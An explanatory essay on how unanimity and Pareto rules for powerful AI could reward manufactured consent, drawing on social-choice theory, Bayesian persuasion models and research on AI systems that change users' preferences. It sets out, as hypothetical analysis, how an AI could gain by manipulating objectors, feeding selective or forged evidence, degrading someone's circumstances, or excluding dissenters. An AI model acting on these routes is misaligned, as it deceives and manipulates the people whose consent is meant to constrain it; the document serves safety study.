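# Preference manipulation and manufactured unanimity in AI systems

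## Why a unanimity rule can reward an AI for changing people

A unanimity rule allows an action only if every affected person consents to it, or at least does not object. Economists have defended such rules since the 1890s as a protection against coercion, and some AI safety researchers want a very powerful AI to follow a similar rule so that it cannot sacrifice some people for the benefit of others. An AI could satisfy the rule by finding a plan that suits everyone, or by changing people until they stop objecting. Unanimity is manufactured when someone who wants it gets it by changing what the objectors believe, want or face, using means that deprive the agreement of its authority. Philosophers disagree about which means do that, but the incentive to use them is easier to explain, and most of the explanation needs only simple arithmetic.

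### Pareto improvements and baselines

Suppose an AI could build a reservoir in a valley with three residents, Ana, Ben and Carl. Compared with leaving the valley alone, the reservoir is worth +6 to Ana, +3 to Ben and -4 to Carl, in units that they can pay one another. The gains exceed the loss by 5, but Carl objects, and under a unanimity rule his objection stops the project. If Ana pays Carl 5, the results become +1, +3 and +1, and all three agree.

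With the payment, the reservoir is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off, judged by each person's own preferences. *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), connects this idea to voting. If each person is the judge of their own interests, an observer can be sure that a change makes nobody worse off only if everyone agrees to it. On this account, the vote also tests whether the payment is large enough, because compensation means whatever it takes to secure agreement.

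Whether a proposal leaves anyone worse off depends on the baseline, the situation it is compared with. In an example from Buchanan and Tullock, a factory's smoke appears to harm its neighbours. If the harm is real, they argue, some scheme that taxes the neighbours and subsidises a smoke-abatement machine can win everyone's assent, and if no scheme can, the harm was only apparent. The neighbours pay because the comparison starts from a factory that already smokes. If it started from clean air, the factory would have to buy their consent. The argument also leaves out neighbours who suffer from the smoke but cannot afford the machine.

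Knut Wicksell, the Swedish economist who put forward the modern version of the rule in 1896, had seen this difficulty. He thought it "a blatant injustice" to make someone pay towards an activity that does not further his interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). *The Impossible Unanimity* (Filoso, 2026) describes his remedy, in which parliament would vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and every participant could veto the package. But Wicksell held that such votes yield justice only if people start from a just distribution of wealth. Repairing an unjust distribution takes something from the rich, who would veto it. Filoso concludes that Wicksell never reconciled the two requirements, and that his best-known successors each dropped one, with Richard Musgrave giving up unanimity and James Buchanan giving up the just starting distribution.

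### Why people who doubt moral facts like the rule

Buchanan, who translated Wicksell's essay into English, gave the rule a philosophical purpose as a test of policy proposals. In *Positive Economics, Welfare Economics, and Political Economy*, Buchanan (1959) treated a proposal as the economist's hypothesis that everyone would accept a change if the losers were fully compensated. The degree of consensus tests that hypothesis. Students For Liberty (2024), summarising the article, call the demand for compensation its most contested part. Buchanan defended it by arguing that people can find out what counts as an improvement only through compensation.

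In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan went further and proposed to define as good "that which emerges from agreement among free men", whatever one thinks of the outcome itself. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), he wrote that no outside observer can set standards of goodness apart from the process by which people reach a result.

A unanimity rule can appeal to subjectivists, in the broad sense of people who think nothing is valuable independently of people's attitudes. If no fact could show that Carl is mistaken about the reservoir, overriding him just puts Ana's and Ben's preferences ahead of his. Under a rule that overrides nobody, no one has to decide whose preferences deserve to win. Econlib's *Constitutional Democracy*, a review of a later book by Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan, states the premise that individuals are the source of all value and that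 no philosopher-king is entitled to define the good for them.

Doubt about moral facts does not by itself lead to the rule. If there are no moral facts, there is no moral fact against overriding Carl. The argument needs a further attitude, such as a dislike of coercion or respect for other people's judgement. Lipka shares the dislike of coercion but, in *Comment on Niclas Berggren's paper "The Calculus of Consent at 50"*, denies both that consensus is the only source of legitimacy and that liberalism can rest on strictly subjectivist grounds. People can also start from agreement without being sceptics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* lists scepticism as one of several motives for doing so, alongside a belief in the importance of self-interest and a wish to take people's disagreements seriously.

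The definition in *The Limits of Liberty* also depends heavily on the word "free". Someone who defines the good as whatever people agree on can condemn a manufactured agreement only for how it came about, not for having a bad outcome.

### The cost of reaching agreement

Few political bodies use unanimity, and Buchanan and Tullock offered an explanation. They imagined a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which side he will be on in future votes. He weighs the harm that other people's decisions may do him against the time and effort of reaching agreement. Their *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* points out that this harm falls to zero under unanimity, because he can block anything that would hurt him. But the time and effort rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. A sensible person may therefore accept majority rule for some matters, and everyone might agree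 unanimously to do so. They argued that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, nobody would have reason to accept less than unanimity.

Much of that cost comes from bargaining. In the valley, any payment from 4 to 6 leaves neither Ana nor Carl worse off, so Carl has reason to exaggerate his loss and Ana has reason to play down her gain. Buchanan and Tullock's *The Costs of Decision-Making* adds that bargaining gets harder in larger groups, because each member can still block the whole group's gain by refusing. In their example, some municipalities let a landowner depart from the zoning rules unless 20 per cent of nearby owners protest. Winning over 80 per cent is far easier than winning over everyone, partly because no single owner's consent is then essential. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, Wicksell also relaxed his unanimity rule, to three quarters or seven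 eighths, because full unanimity would make collective projects too costly to arrange.

A capable AI could shift this balance by searching through millions of packages of payments and side conditions and finding acceptable ones that human negotiators would miss. If reaching agreement then took almost no time or effort, Buchanan and Tullock's reason for settling for less than unanimity would largely disappear, and the rule would look better for an AI than it ever did for a parliament. But an AI that can predict which package Carl will accept can probably also predict what would change his mind.

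### A Pareto rule for a superintelligence

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad, made a proposal of this kind in 2023. Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* outlines a design in which people confine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and take from it only plans for limited tasks. Each plan must come with a formal proof that it meets a specification the stakeholders have negotiated. The last problem on the list is ethical. Davidad thinks designers ought to propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens", judged both by the citizens themselves and by a more impersonal measure of well-being.

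Davidad would choose among such plans by looking for a Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains over a fallback. If the fallback in the valley is no reservoir, and only Ana pays, the solution is a payment of 5, because the gains of 1, 3 and 1 multiply to 3 and any other payment gives a smaller product. Davidad instead measures gains against a "random dictator" policy, a lottery in which one randomly drawn person gets to choose.

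Thomas Cederborg, who studies what would happen if various proposed goals for a powerful AI were successfully implemented, objected that the lottery rewards cruelty. A fanatic who would use his turn to have heretics tortured can extract concessions from everyone who fears he will be drawn. Davidad answered that the dictator could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world without superintelligence. This rules out torture, because it would leave its victims worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

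Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that when a group is large, anything a powerful AI could do, including nothing, makes things worse for someone. Two people are enough to produce this deadlock. Bob believes that such a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI at all than one that controls the world's fate and neglects this duty. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave refuses to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than at the baseline, and if it doesn't, Bob is worse off. Considering more possible actions does not help, because each one either includes the punishment or omits it.

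One answer is that a hostile person will usually accept a deal that benefits his enemies if he gets enough in return. Suppose nine heretics and one fanatic are sharing twenty cakes, and the fanatic values each cake he gets at +1 and each cake a heretic gets at -1. If he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 2 and each heretic gains 1. The division is unfair, but it is a Pareto improvement. Cederborg accepts that many fanatics would take such a deal. His argument is about someone like Bob, who would refuse no matter how much he was offered.

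Another answer is to change the baseline to a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that Bob can no longer object to its mere existence. Cederborg then introduces a second objector, who does not think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything. He is offended as soon as it acts at all, so he blocks every action.

The argument is logically valid, because if one person absolutely demands something and another absolutely refuses it, no action is permitted. We don't know whether people like Bob exist, or whether they would keep these values after learning more and thinking longer. But with billions of people holding vetoes, it would be rash to assume there are none, since a trait found in only one person in a million would still belong to about 8,000 people in a population of eight billion. Davidad's wording, "as close as possible", avoids the deadlock because it does not demand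 a perfect Pareto improvement, but somebody must then decide whose objections to set aside.

### When changing people pays

In the valley example, suppose that the AI works for Ana and bears the cost of getting the reservoir approved. The reservoir is worth 6 to the AI. Compensating Carl costs at least 4, which leaves the AI with at most 2. If it could instead change Carl's mind at a cost of 1, perhaps with a few weeks of well-chosen messages, it would be left with 5, at least 3 more than from the honest deal.

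Now suppose that Carl would not consent for any payment, because the water would cover his parents' graves. The honest course then yields nothing, since the reservoir stays unbuilt, while influence still yields 5. The advantage of influence has grown from 3 to 5, although the reservoir and the AI's ability to persuade have not changed.

In general, let B be what the action is worth to the AI, c the smallest payment that would win the objector's consent, and k the cost of changing the objector's mind, including any expected penalty if the attempt fails or comes to light. Honest dealing yields B - c if that is positive, and otherwise zero. Influence yields B - k. The difference between the two is

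min(B, c) - k.

An AI gains from influencing the objector when doing so takes fewer resources than the action is worth (B) and fewer than the smallest deal the objector would accept (c). The incentive rises with c until c reaches B, when no deal is worth making. From that point, the AI can gain from the action only by changing the objector. Cederborg's argument bears on manipulation because the more people there are like Bob, the fewer true Pareto improvements exist, and the more often an AI trying to act can get unanimity only by changing somebody's mind.

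A unanimity rule also concentrates the pressure on the last person to object. Buchanan and Tullock noted that each person's consent is worth the full gain to the group, which explains why holding out is profitable. An AI stands to gain the same amount by converting the last holdout, so the veto that protects Carl also gives the AI a reason to change his mind. Under the 80 per cent zoning rule, the AI has less to gain from working on any particular stubborn owner because another owner's consent would serve instead, although the other owners can then outvote him.

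An AI that served all three residents could still have reason to change Carl's mind, depending on which preferences it used to add up benefits. If it used their original preferences, Ana's payment to Carl would be a transfer with no overall cost, so the AI would prefer paying him (a total of 5) to spending 1 on changing his mind (a total of 4). If it used the preferences people hold afterwards, Carl's loss would no longer count once he had become indifferent to the reservoir. Changing his mind would then give a total of 8 (9 minus the cost of 1), so the AI would prefer that to paying him.

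The incentive requires three conditions: the AI gains from acting, it can influence the objectors easily enough, and their consent is assessed after they have been influenced. The third condition concerns the consulted preferences, meaning the preferences that determine whether someone counts as consenting. Suppose that the rule only defines which acts the AI may take, and that consent depends on the preferences Carl holds today. Those preferences then apply to the whole plan, including the weeks of well-chosen messages, and he says no. Changing his preferences later gains the AI nothing, because his later opinion does not affect what it may do.

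Cederborg makes a related point about the Pareto proposal, in which the rule is part of the definition of the AI's goal. Until the rule has settled which actions are permitted, there is no clever AI that wants any to be permitted. If none are, the AI's cleverness only helps it confirm that. But the system's designers may well want it to do something, and they could look for a way of "extrapolating" Bob (predicting what he would want on reflection) that happens to turn him into someone who no longer minds. Cederborg thinks this search would be a very bad idea.

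Fixing preferences in advance also has a drawback. If Carl objects only because he wrongly believes that the water will reach his house, a rule tied to his present view will still count his objection after he learns he was wrong. To allow for learning, the rule must give some weight to later opinions, but this restores the AI's incentive to change them. Formal models of AI systems that can change their users' preferences support this point, since influencing users can be the optimal policy in those models.

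Davidad's design works mainly by discouraging influence. It penalises plans that push the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI acted. It also keeps the system's model of human behaviour deliberately vague, so that the surest way to avoid disturbing people is to leave them alone. When a reader asked about AI-driven propaganda, Davidad replied that these provisions would steer the search away from it, unless someone misused the design by adding a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language. The reader objected that any useful plan has countless side effects on people, and could not see how a measure of divergence would permit those while ruling out propaganda. That worry seems fair, since the protection can only be as good as the measure, and the list does not define one.

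### The routes to unanimity

An AI facing Carl's objection could change several things, most obviously its offer. It could pay him, move the dam upstream or relocate the graves. Advocates of unanimity had in mind plans that win people over in this way.

The AI can also change his information. It might show him a survey proving that his house will stay dry, a false survey, or a true one with the alarming page left out. His consent looks the same in all three cases, so a rule that records only consent cannot distinguish them.

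Third, the AI can change his tastes, so that he cares less about the valley while knowing exactly what he knew before. It can also change his circumstances. Suppose it is responsible for maintaining the road to Carl's farm and lets the road decay until staying put is worth 5 less to him. If the comparison is with his life as it now stands, a reservoir that would once have left him 4 worse off leaves him 1 better off, and he signs. Whether this works depends on the baseline. The plan fails the test if the baseline is a valley in which the AI never acted, because Carl is still 4 worse off. But if the baseline is whatever will happen to him if he refuses, the AI can lower it simply by making refusal worse.

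Finally, the AI can leave Carl as he is and change whose view counts and how. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) sorts these possibilities under standing (who counts as a member of society), measurement (how the system finds out what each member values) and aggregation (how it combines the answers). Baum also separates tampering with a system's design from tampering with the world in which it runs. To manipulate standing, designers can count only their allies, or an outsider can kill his rivals. To manipulate measurement, designers can ask loaded questions, or an outsider can forcibly assimilate people who hold other values. For aggregation, Baum gives only a design example, gerrymandering, because he treats any change to how values are combined as a change to the design.

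Baum's starkest case concerns standing, the question of whose values count. If an AI follows the values of everyone alive, someone could make society unanimous by killing everyone who disagrees with him. Baum warns that a framework that ignores such acts may even create an incentive for them. He writes mostly about people who want to steer an AI, but his categories apply just as well to an AI that tries to change people.

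Standing, measurement and aggregation can be manipulated somewhat differently under unanimity than under majority rule. Baum worries that if AI systems gain standing, someone could outvote everyone else by making many copies of them. Under a unanimity rule, adding supporters doesn't help because Carl can still veto the plan, but removing him may be enough. The AI could define the affected group as those who will drink the water, or persuade Carl to move away before the vote. It could manipulate measurement by asking him a loaded question, such as whether he opposes clean water for his neighbours. It could manipulate aggregation by treating the valley as a single household with Ana as its head, or by counting an unanswered letter as consent.

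Baum uses "manipulation" for any act that shifts society's aggregate values in the direction the actor wants. That includes teaching ethics, which he considers good, so his categories identify where someone intervened without settling whether the intervention was legitimate. He adds that the standard for judging legitimacy cannot come from the aggregate values themselves.

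## Models of persuasion that leave preferences unchanged

An AI that wants Carl's consent to the reservoir doesn't need to change what he cares about if it can choose what he learns. Economists have studied this kind of influence in models where voters keep the same preferences, know what the sender of the information wants, and draw correct conclusions from what they learn. The sender still benefits a good deal from controlling the evidence. A unanimity rule reduces that benefit but doesn't eliminate it.

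### Persuading one voter

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the standard model with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The same numbers work for a vote on a project that is good with probability 0.3. A voter gains 1 from approving a good project and loses 1 from approving a bad one, so she approves if she thinks the project is at least 50 per cent likely to be good. Without further evidence she rejects it, but if she could learn the truth, she would approve 30 per cent of the time.

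The sender wants the voter to approve every project, good or bad, and he designs the test she will rely on. His best test always recommends a good project and recommends a bad one with probability 3/7. Out of every 100 projects, it recommends all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones. A recommended project is then exactly 50 per cent likely to be good, so the voter approves it, and approval rises to 60 per cent. She knows all along that 70 per cent of projects are bad and that the sender designed the test to win as many approvals as possible.

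The receiver's beliefs after the test must average out to the belief she started with, so the sender cannot make her more optimistic on average. In this example, the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is her starting belief. If she starts at p and needs at least t to approve, with t above p, he can win approval at most p/t of the time. He reaches that limit by designing the test so that her belief is exactly t when she approves and 0 when she rejects.

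The voter gains nothing on average from the test, because the 30 good projects and the 30 bad ones cancel out. She would have done equally well without it, by rejecting everything, whereas knowing the truth would have brought her an average of 0.3. Her approval is also fragile, because a recommendation leaves her exactly undecided. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that even a little further evidence would then help her.

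### Adding a stricter voter

A second voter, who loses 1.5 from a bad project, now sees the same recommendations. She approves only if the probability that the project is good is at least 0.6, where her expected gain (0.6 × 1) covers her expected loss (0.4 × 1.5). The sender can now recommend at most 2/7 of bad projects (20 out of 70), and unanimous approval falls to 50 per cent. On average, the stricter voter gains nothing, while the more lenient one gains 0.1 because she would have accepted weaker evidence.

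Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, prove that the strictest voter sets the limit in this way for a group of any size, provided that a project good for one member is good for all. In the *Supplement to "Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent"* (2018), they show that removing a voter never lowers the sender's chance of success, and that voters who already favour the project go along with the others. In the example, the strict voter lowers the sender's chance by 10 percentage points. An AI in the sender's position could recover those points by excluding her from the vote, or by making her less averse to bad projects, which would change her tastes.

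### Evidence tailored to each voter

Most of Bardhi and Guo's work concerns projects that can be good for one voter and bad for another. Each voter gains 1 if the project is good for her and loses an amount that varies by voter if it is bad for her. The strictest voter is the one with the most to lose. Each voter starts with the same estimate of the chance that the project is good for her, and none would approve it without evidence. Before anyone, including the sender, knows how the project will turn out, he announces how he will test it. Each voter then receives a recommendation.

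In what Bardhi and Guo call general persuasion, a voter's recommendation can depend on how the project affects every voter. This lets the sender offset one voter's bad cases against another's good ones. In one of their examples, the project has a 90 per cent chance of being good for each of three voters, independently of the others, and a bad result would mean losses of 20, 15 and about 10 respectively. Under the sender's best policy, a project that is good for the two strictest voters always passes, even if it is bad for the third. The sender leaves the strictest voters with no average gain, and only the most lenient can gain on average. A voter who approves can never be certain that the project is good for her, so every voter sometimes approves a project that harms her.

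In individual persuasion, the recommendation a voter receives can depend only on how the project affects her, as when each of several regulators sees evidence about her own area. The sender always recommends the project to a voter it suits, and he chooses how often to recommend it to a voter it harms. Bardhi and Guo show that he divides the group into at most three parts. The most demanding voters learn the truth about their own case, and those in the middle get partial information. The most lenient are rubber-stampers, who always receive a recommendation and approve whenever the others do.

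Two of their examples show the pattern. The project has about a 26 per cent chance of suiting each of three voters, and it usually suits all of them or none. When the voters would lose 41, 40 and 39 from a bad project, the sender never recommends one to the strictest voter, but he recommends it to the other two with probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.64. When the losses are 31, 30 and 24, the probabilities are 0.003, 0.516 and 1, so the strictest voter gets nearly perfect information and the most lenient gets none.

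The sender gives the best evidence to the voter who is hardest to please. Under unanimity, a vote matters only if everyone else approves, so each voter asks what she would believe in that event. If the strictest voter approves only projects that suit her, and her interests tend to align with the others', her approval is strong evidence that the project suits them too. The sender can then give them weaker evidence of their own. He uses the strictest voter for this because she would need accurate information anyway, so making it perfect loses him few approvals.

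The sender benefits from complete honesty towards the strictest voter only in groups of three or more, and only if the voters' interests overlap moderately. If their interests are independent, the others learn nothing from one voter's approval, so the sender has to persuade each of them as if she were alone. If their interests are nearly the same, the others will follow the strictest voter even when her evidence is imperfect.

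The sender does at least as well under general persuasion as under individual persuasion, and the reverse is true for the strictest voter. Limiting an AI to evidence about each person's own stakes would therefore tend to protect the most demanding people, although it can leave some lenient voters worse off. Publishing all the recommendations would not help in this model, because each voter already reasons as if everyone else had approved.

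### Why weaker voting rules give less protection

A unanimity rule gives an AI a reason to work on the last objector, as the last section explained, but Bardhi and Guo's comparison with other rules counts in favour of unanimity. If the project needs approval from only some of the voters, and recommendations can depend on everyone's interests, the sender can get as close as he likes to certain approval.

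The trick is easiest to see with two voters when one approval is enough to pass a project. The sender nearly always recommends approval to both. On rare occasions he recommends it to only one, mainly when the project is good for both. A voter told to approve knows that her vote matters only if the other was told to reject, and in that case the project is probably good, so she approves. But both voters are almost always told to approve, and the project then passes whatever its quality.

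Few real voters would reason this carefully about when their vote matters, so the result does not predict how a majority vote would go. But the contrast between the rules does not depend on the details. Under unanimity, the sender needs every voter to find approval worthwhile in the cases where the project goes ahead, while under a weaker rule he needs this only in the rare cases where one vote decides the outcome. Bardhi and Guo conclude that unanimity is the better rule when a sender talks to voters in private and can offer evidence on every aspect of a project.

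### Senders who can lie

These results assume that the sender commits to a test, meaning that he chooses it in public and cannot hide or alter the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the examples of prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and drug companies, which must register a trial before it starts. An AI system that answers the same kind of question many thousands of times might come close to this kind of commitment, since outsiders could measure how often its recommendations are right.

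Kamenica and Gentzkow show that part of the assumption is unnecessary, because the outcome stays the same if the sender may withhold results, as long as the voter can verify whatever the sender reports. They also prove that no sender gains more without commitment than with it, so approval in the example cannot exceed 60 per cent however the sender communicates. If the sender can say anything without penalty, he will recommend every project, the voter will ignore him, and approval will fall to zero.

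*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies senders who are only sometimes credible. An institution issues its official report with a certain probability. Otherwise the sender dictates the message, and the audience cannot tell the difference. In the one-voter example, the sender keeps his 60 per cent as long as the official report is issued at least 4/7 of the time. At that minimum, if the official report is always truthful and the sender recommends every project when he dictates the message, bad projects are recommended 3/7 of the time. With any less credibility, the voter rejects everything. For the stricter voter, who needs a probability of 0.6, the minimum is 5/7.

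Li and Xu (2024), in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, study a proposer who runs a public test, privately sees the result and can lie about it freely. Unlike Bardhi and Guo's sender, she has a stake in the project and can drop it. The other party, the agent, knows his own preferences better than she does. Li and Xu find that she needs only a pass-or-fail test. If two results both led her to propose the project, she would always report the more persuasive one, so the agent would not believe her about which had occurred.

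She can also gain by learning less. Suppose the project is worth θ to her and 1/3 - θ to the agent, where θ is equally likely to be anything from -1 to 1. If she learns θ exactly, she will propose the project whenever θ is positive. The average θ of the projects she proposes is then 1/2, so the agent expects to lose 1/6 and refuses. If she commits to a test that shows her only whether θ is above -1/3, and proposes when it is, that average falls to 1/3. The agent now expects to break even, and he accepts. He can trust the offer more because she can no longer pick out the cases that are best for her and worst for him.

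No test works if θ is on average so high that the agent would reject the project before hearing anything. A proposal then only makes him more pessimistic, since it suggests that θ is higher still. The project never goes ahead, even if it would benefit both of them at some values of θ. Li and Xu also construct a case in which the proposer can win consent only if her gains in some states shrink, because she then has less reason to lie. By the same logic, people should find it easier to trust an AI with less to gain from acting.

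Li and Xu show that a proposer facing several agents has to persuade only the least willing one, and the rest will follow. So the least willing agent still sets the limit when the sender can lie, but the exact approval rates in the earlier examples depend on commitment.

The models also depend on voters updating correctly. If a voter believed every recommendation, the sender would recommend all 100 projects, and she would approve 30 good ones and 70 bad ones, for an average loss of 0.4. A voter who distrusted all evidence would never approve anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms its audience, limited rationality may be the cause. Experiments are needed to show how real people respond to an AI.

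### Agreement from conflicting beliefs

So far the voters have started from the same beliefs. Voters who start from different beliefs can agree on an action for reasons that cannot all be true, which Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls spurious unanimity. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and others because they expect it to make life a little more convenient without changing much else.

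Mongin argues that this agreement gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge. In his view, a bare preference is not a reason for anyone else to act, so the outside body has to look at people's reasons. Here those reasons conflict, and they give it no reason to build the bridge or to oppose it. The argument doesn't depend on anyone being irrational, but it does depend on the premise about bare preferences. Buchanan, who treated consensus as the test of a proposal, would presumably have rejected that premise.

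*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a starker example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at -5. Both prefer to fight only because each thinks he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning.

The same thing can happen in the valley. Suppose Ana and Ben share the water but could ask a court to award all of it to one of them. The winner would gain 10 and the loser would lose 30, so together they would lose 20 whoever won. If each is 85 per cent sure of winning, each expects to gain 0.85 × 10 - 0.15 × 30 = 4, and both agree to go to court. Each needs a chance above 75 per cent for the case to be worth bringing, but their true chances add up to 100 per cent, so they could not both be willing if they agreed on the probability that Ana would win.

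An AI could produce this agreement by telling Ana that her claim is strong and telling Ben that his is. If they started from the same beliefs and reasoned like Bardhi and Guo's voters, the scheme would fail. Ana would consider what Ben must have heard to be willing to sign, and they could not both expect to gain in the cases where both sign. The AI therefore needs people who do not know what it tells others, who do not think through what the others' consent implies, or who disagreed from the start.

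An AI need not tell people anything for them to agree for contradictory reasons. Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, there is some action they will both prefer for contradictory reasons. People rank outcomes in opposite ways whenever the question is who pays whom. An AI looking for a package that everyone will sign could therefore settle on disguised bets, in which each person expects the others to lose.

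### Counting only agreement that a shared belief could support

Unanimity can depend on conflicting beliefs, so Gilboa and colleagues propose that society follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities that matter to the choice. Earlier theorems had shown that a society cannot respect every unanimous preference and also weigh risks as consistently as its members do, unless it copies some member's beliefs or tastes. Under the restricted rule, it can weigh risks consistently by combining everyone's beliefs into one weighted sum and everyone's tastes into another.

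Requiring identical beliefs would disqualify many sensible deals. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, instead ask whether everyone involved would still want the deal if they shared some single belief. Swapping apples for bananas passes this test because it depends only on tastes. A bet on the price of oil fails because no probability makes both sides expect to win. Ana and Ben's lawsuit also fails. The paper also describes an inventor who is 90 per cent sure her company will succeed and an investor who puts the chance at 30 per cent. He pays the $1 million cost in return for half of a $10 million profit. This deal passes because he would want it at any probability above 1/6, and she would want it at either estimate because she cannot bear the risk alone.

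A regulator can apply the test without knowing what anyone believes, because it requires only each person's gains and losses in each possible outcome. But the test is lenient, because the shared belief may be one that nobody holds. Mongin's bridge would probably pass. Suppose the people who want change would also welcome a little convenience. Then both groups would want the bridge if they believed that the neighbour would leave them alone.

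Other economists have proposed different conditions. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong require the shared belief to be a mixture of the beliefs people hold. Gayer counts a deal only if everyone gains according to everyone's beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) develops a principle based on tastes, which respects unanimity where people do not disagree about how good the possible outcomes are.

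People can also share a belief and all be wrong because each has a different piece of the evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with few white balls, put it back, and see only their own. Suppose that one ball in ten is white, that both people draw white, and that a plan will succeed only if exactly one of them drew white. Each thinks it 90 per cent likely that the other drew black, so both support the plan, which is certain to fail. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this kind of case "complementary ignorance" and notes that the 2004 rule would make society follow the mistaken agreement. The 2013 test would also accept the agreement, since the two people share a belief that supports the plan.

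An AI could arrange this by giving each person half of a warning. Openness would help here because, as Mongin observes, once each person knows what the other has concluded, both can work out that there are two white balls, and both change their minds. Openness helps less when people start from different assumptions, because they may still disagree after sharing everything they know.

None of these repairs deals with a falsehood that everyone believes. If an AI shows the whole valley the same forged survey, the residents' beliefs agree and their consent passes every test based on conflicts between them. Consent won by the selective recommendations described earlier also passes, because the voters share a belief that is correct given what the sender let them learn. An AI subject only to a test for conflicting beliefs could therefore pass it by telling everyone the same story.

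## Models of AI systems that can change preferences

In the persuasion models, a sender could change only what voters believed. An AI that talks with someone for months may also change what that person wants, and even short conversations can have some effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes shifts in moral judgement that lasted at least two weeks.

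If people's preferences can change, telling an AI to satisfy them doesn't settle what it should do. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some anyway. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then be satisfied with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

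### A reward function that depends on the person

Designers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. In each round the AI observes the state of the world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward from a fixed reward function. Designers train the AI to find a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximises the expected total reward over some number of rounds, called the horizon.

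Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change along with the person. Their model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S contains the possible states of the outside world, A contains the AI's actions, and Θ contains the person's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an action, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and R_θ is the reward function for a person in that state. T gives the probability that an action taken in state s, with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to a new state s′ and a new cognitive state θ′, so an action can change the person as well as the world.

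Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which scores every action the AI could take, including actions it would take after the person had changed. The model can therefore represent someone who objects today to treatment he would welcome after receiving it.

Judging whether an AI influenced someone requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare against an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing in every round. The person may still change under this policy, and the probabilities of each sequence of cognitive states are called the natural evolution of the person's rewards. A policy influences the person if it produces different probabilities. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person.

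This definition is broad enough to cover teaching, preventing a change that would otherwise have happened, and side effects from which the AI gains nothing. It also depends on what counts as doing nothing, which is unclear for a system such as a news feed that must show its users something. Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction in one example, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary.

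### How influence repays its cost

In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in his natural state, in which he scores a round of conspiracy content at -100 and a round of inaction at 10. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at 100 and inaction at -100. If the AI then does nothing for a round, he returns to his natural state.

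Suppose the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, where Bob scores each round by the preferences he has when the AI acts. Showing him the content scores -100 in the first round and 100 in each later round, while inaction scores 10 in every round. Over two rounds, showing the content totals 0 and inaction totals 20. Over three rounds, the totals are 100 and 30. An AI that plans three or more rounds ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he would have refused if asked beforehand.

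Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states, a finite number of world states, predictable consequences and no way back once the person has changed. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per round that policy π earns in the long run, starting from world state s and cognitive state θ, with each round scored by the person as he then is. Let θ₀ be the original cognitive state and θ₁ the changed one, which the person first enters in world state s₁. Theorem 1 states that if some policy π satisfies

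r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) - max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where ε is positive and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never changes the person, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes him.

The reason is that the loss from changing someone occurs once, while the benefit recurs. If the change loses C in total reward and raises the reward by g in each later round, the gains make up for the loss after about C/g rounds, however large C is. Bob's case falls just outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same reasoning applies, with a long-run average of 100 per round after the change and 10 without it. The theorem is also relevant to an AI that repeatedly needs someone's consent. The first section compared the loss from changing an objector with the value of a single action, but such an AI could weigh that loss against the value of every later action he would have blocked.

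One objection is that Bob's -100 is too small a penalty for becoming a different person, and that his natural self should assign a larger one when the horizon is longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to protect his way of life, and the two selves would keep escalating without end. This shows how heavily the result depends on adding up scores from different selves as if they were in the same units, an assumption they regard as contested.

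### Shorter horizons

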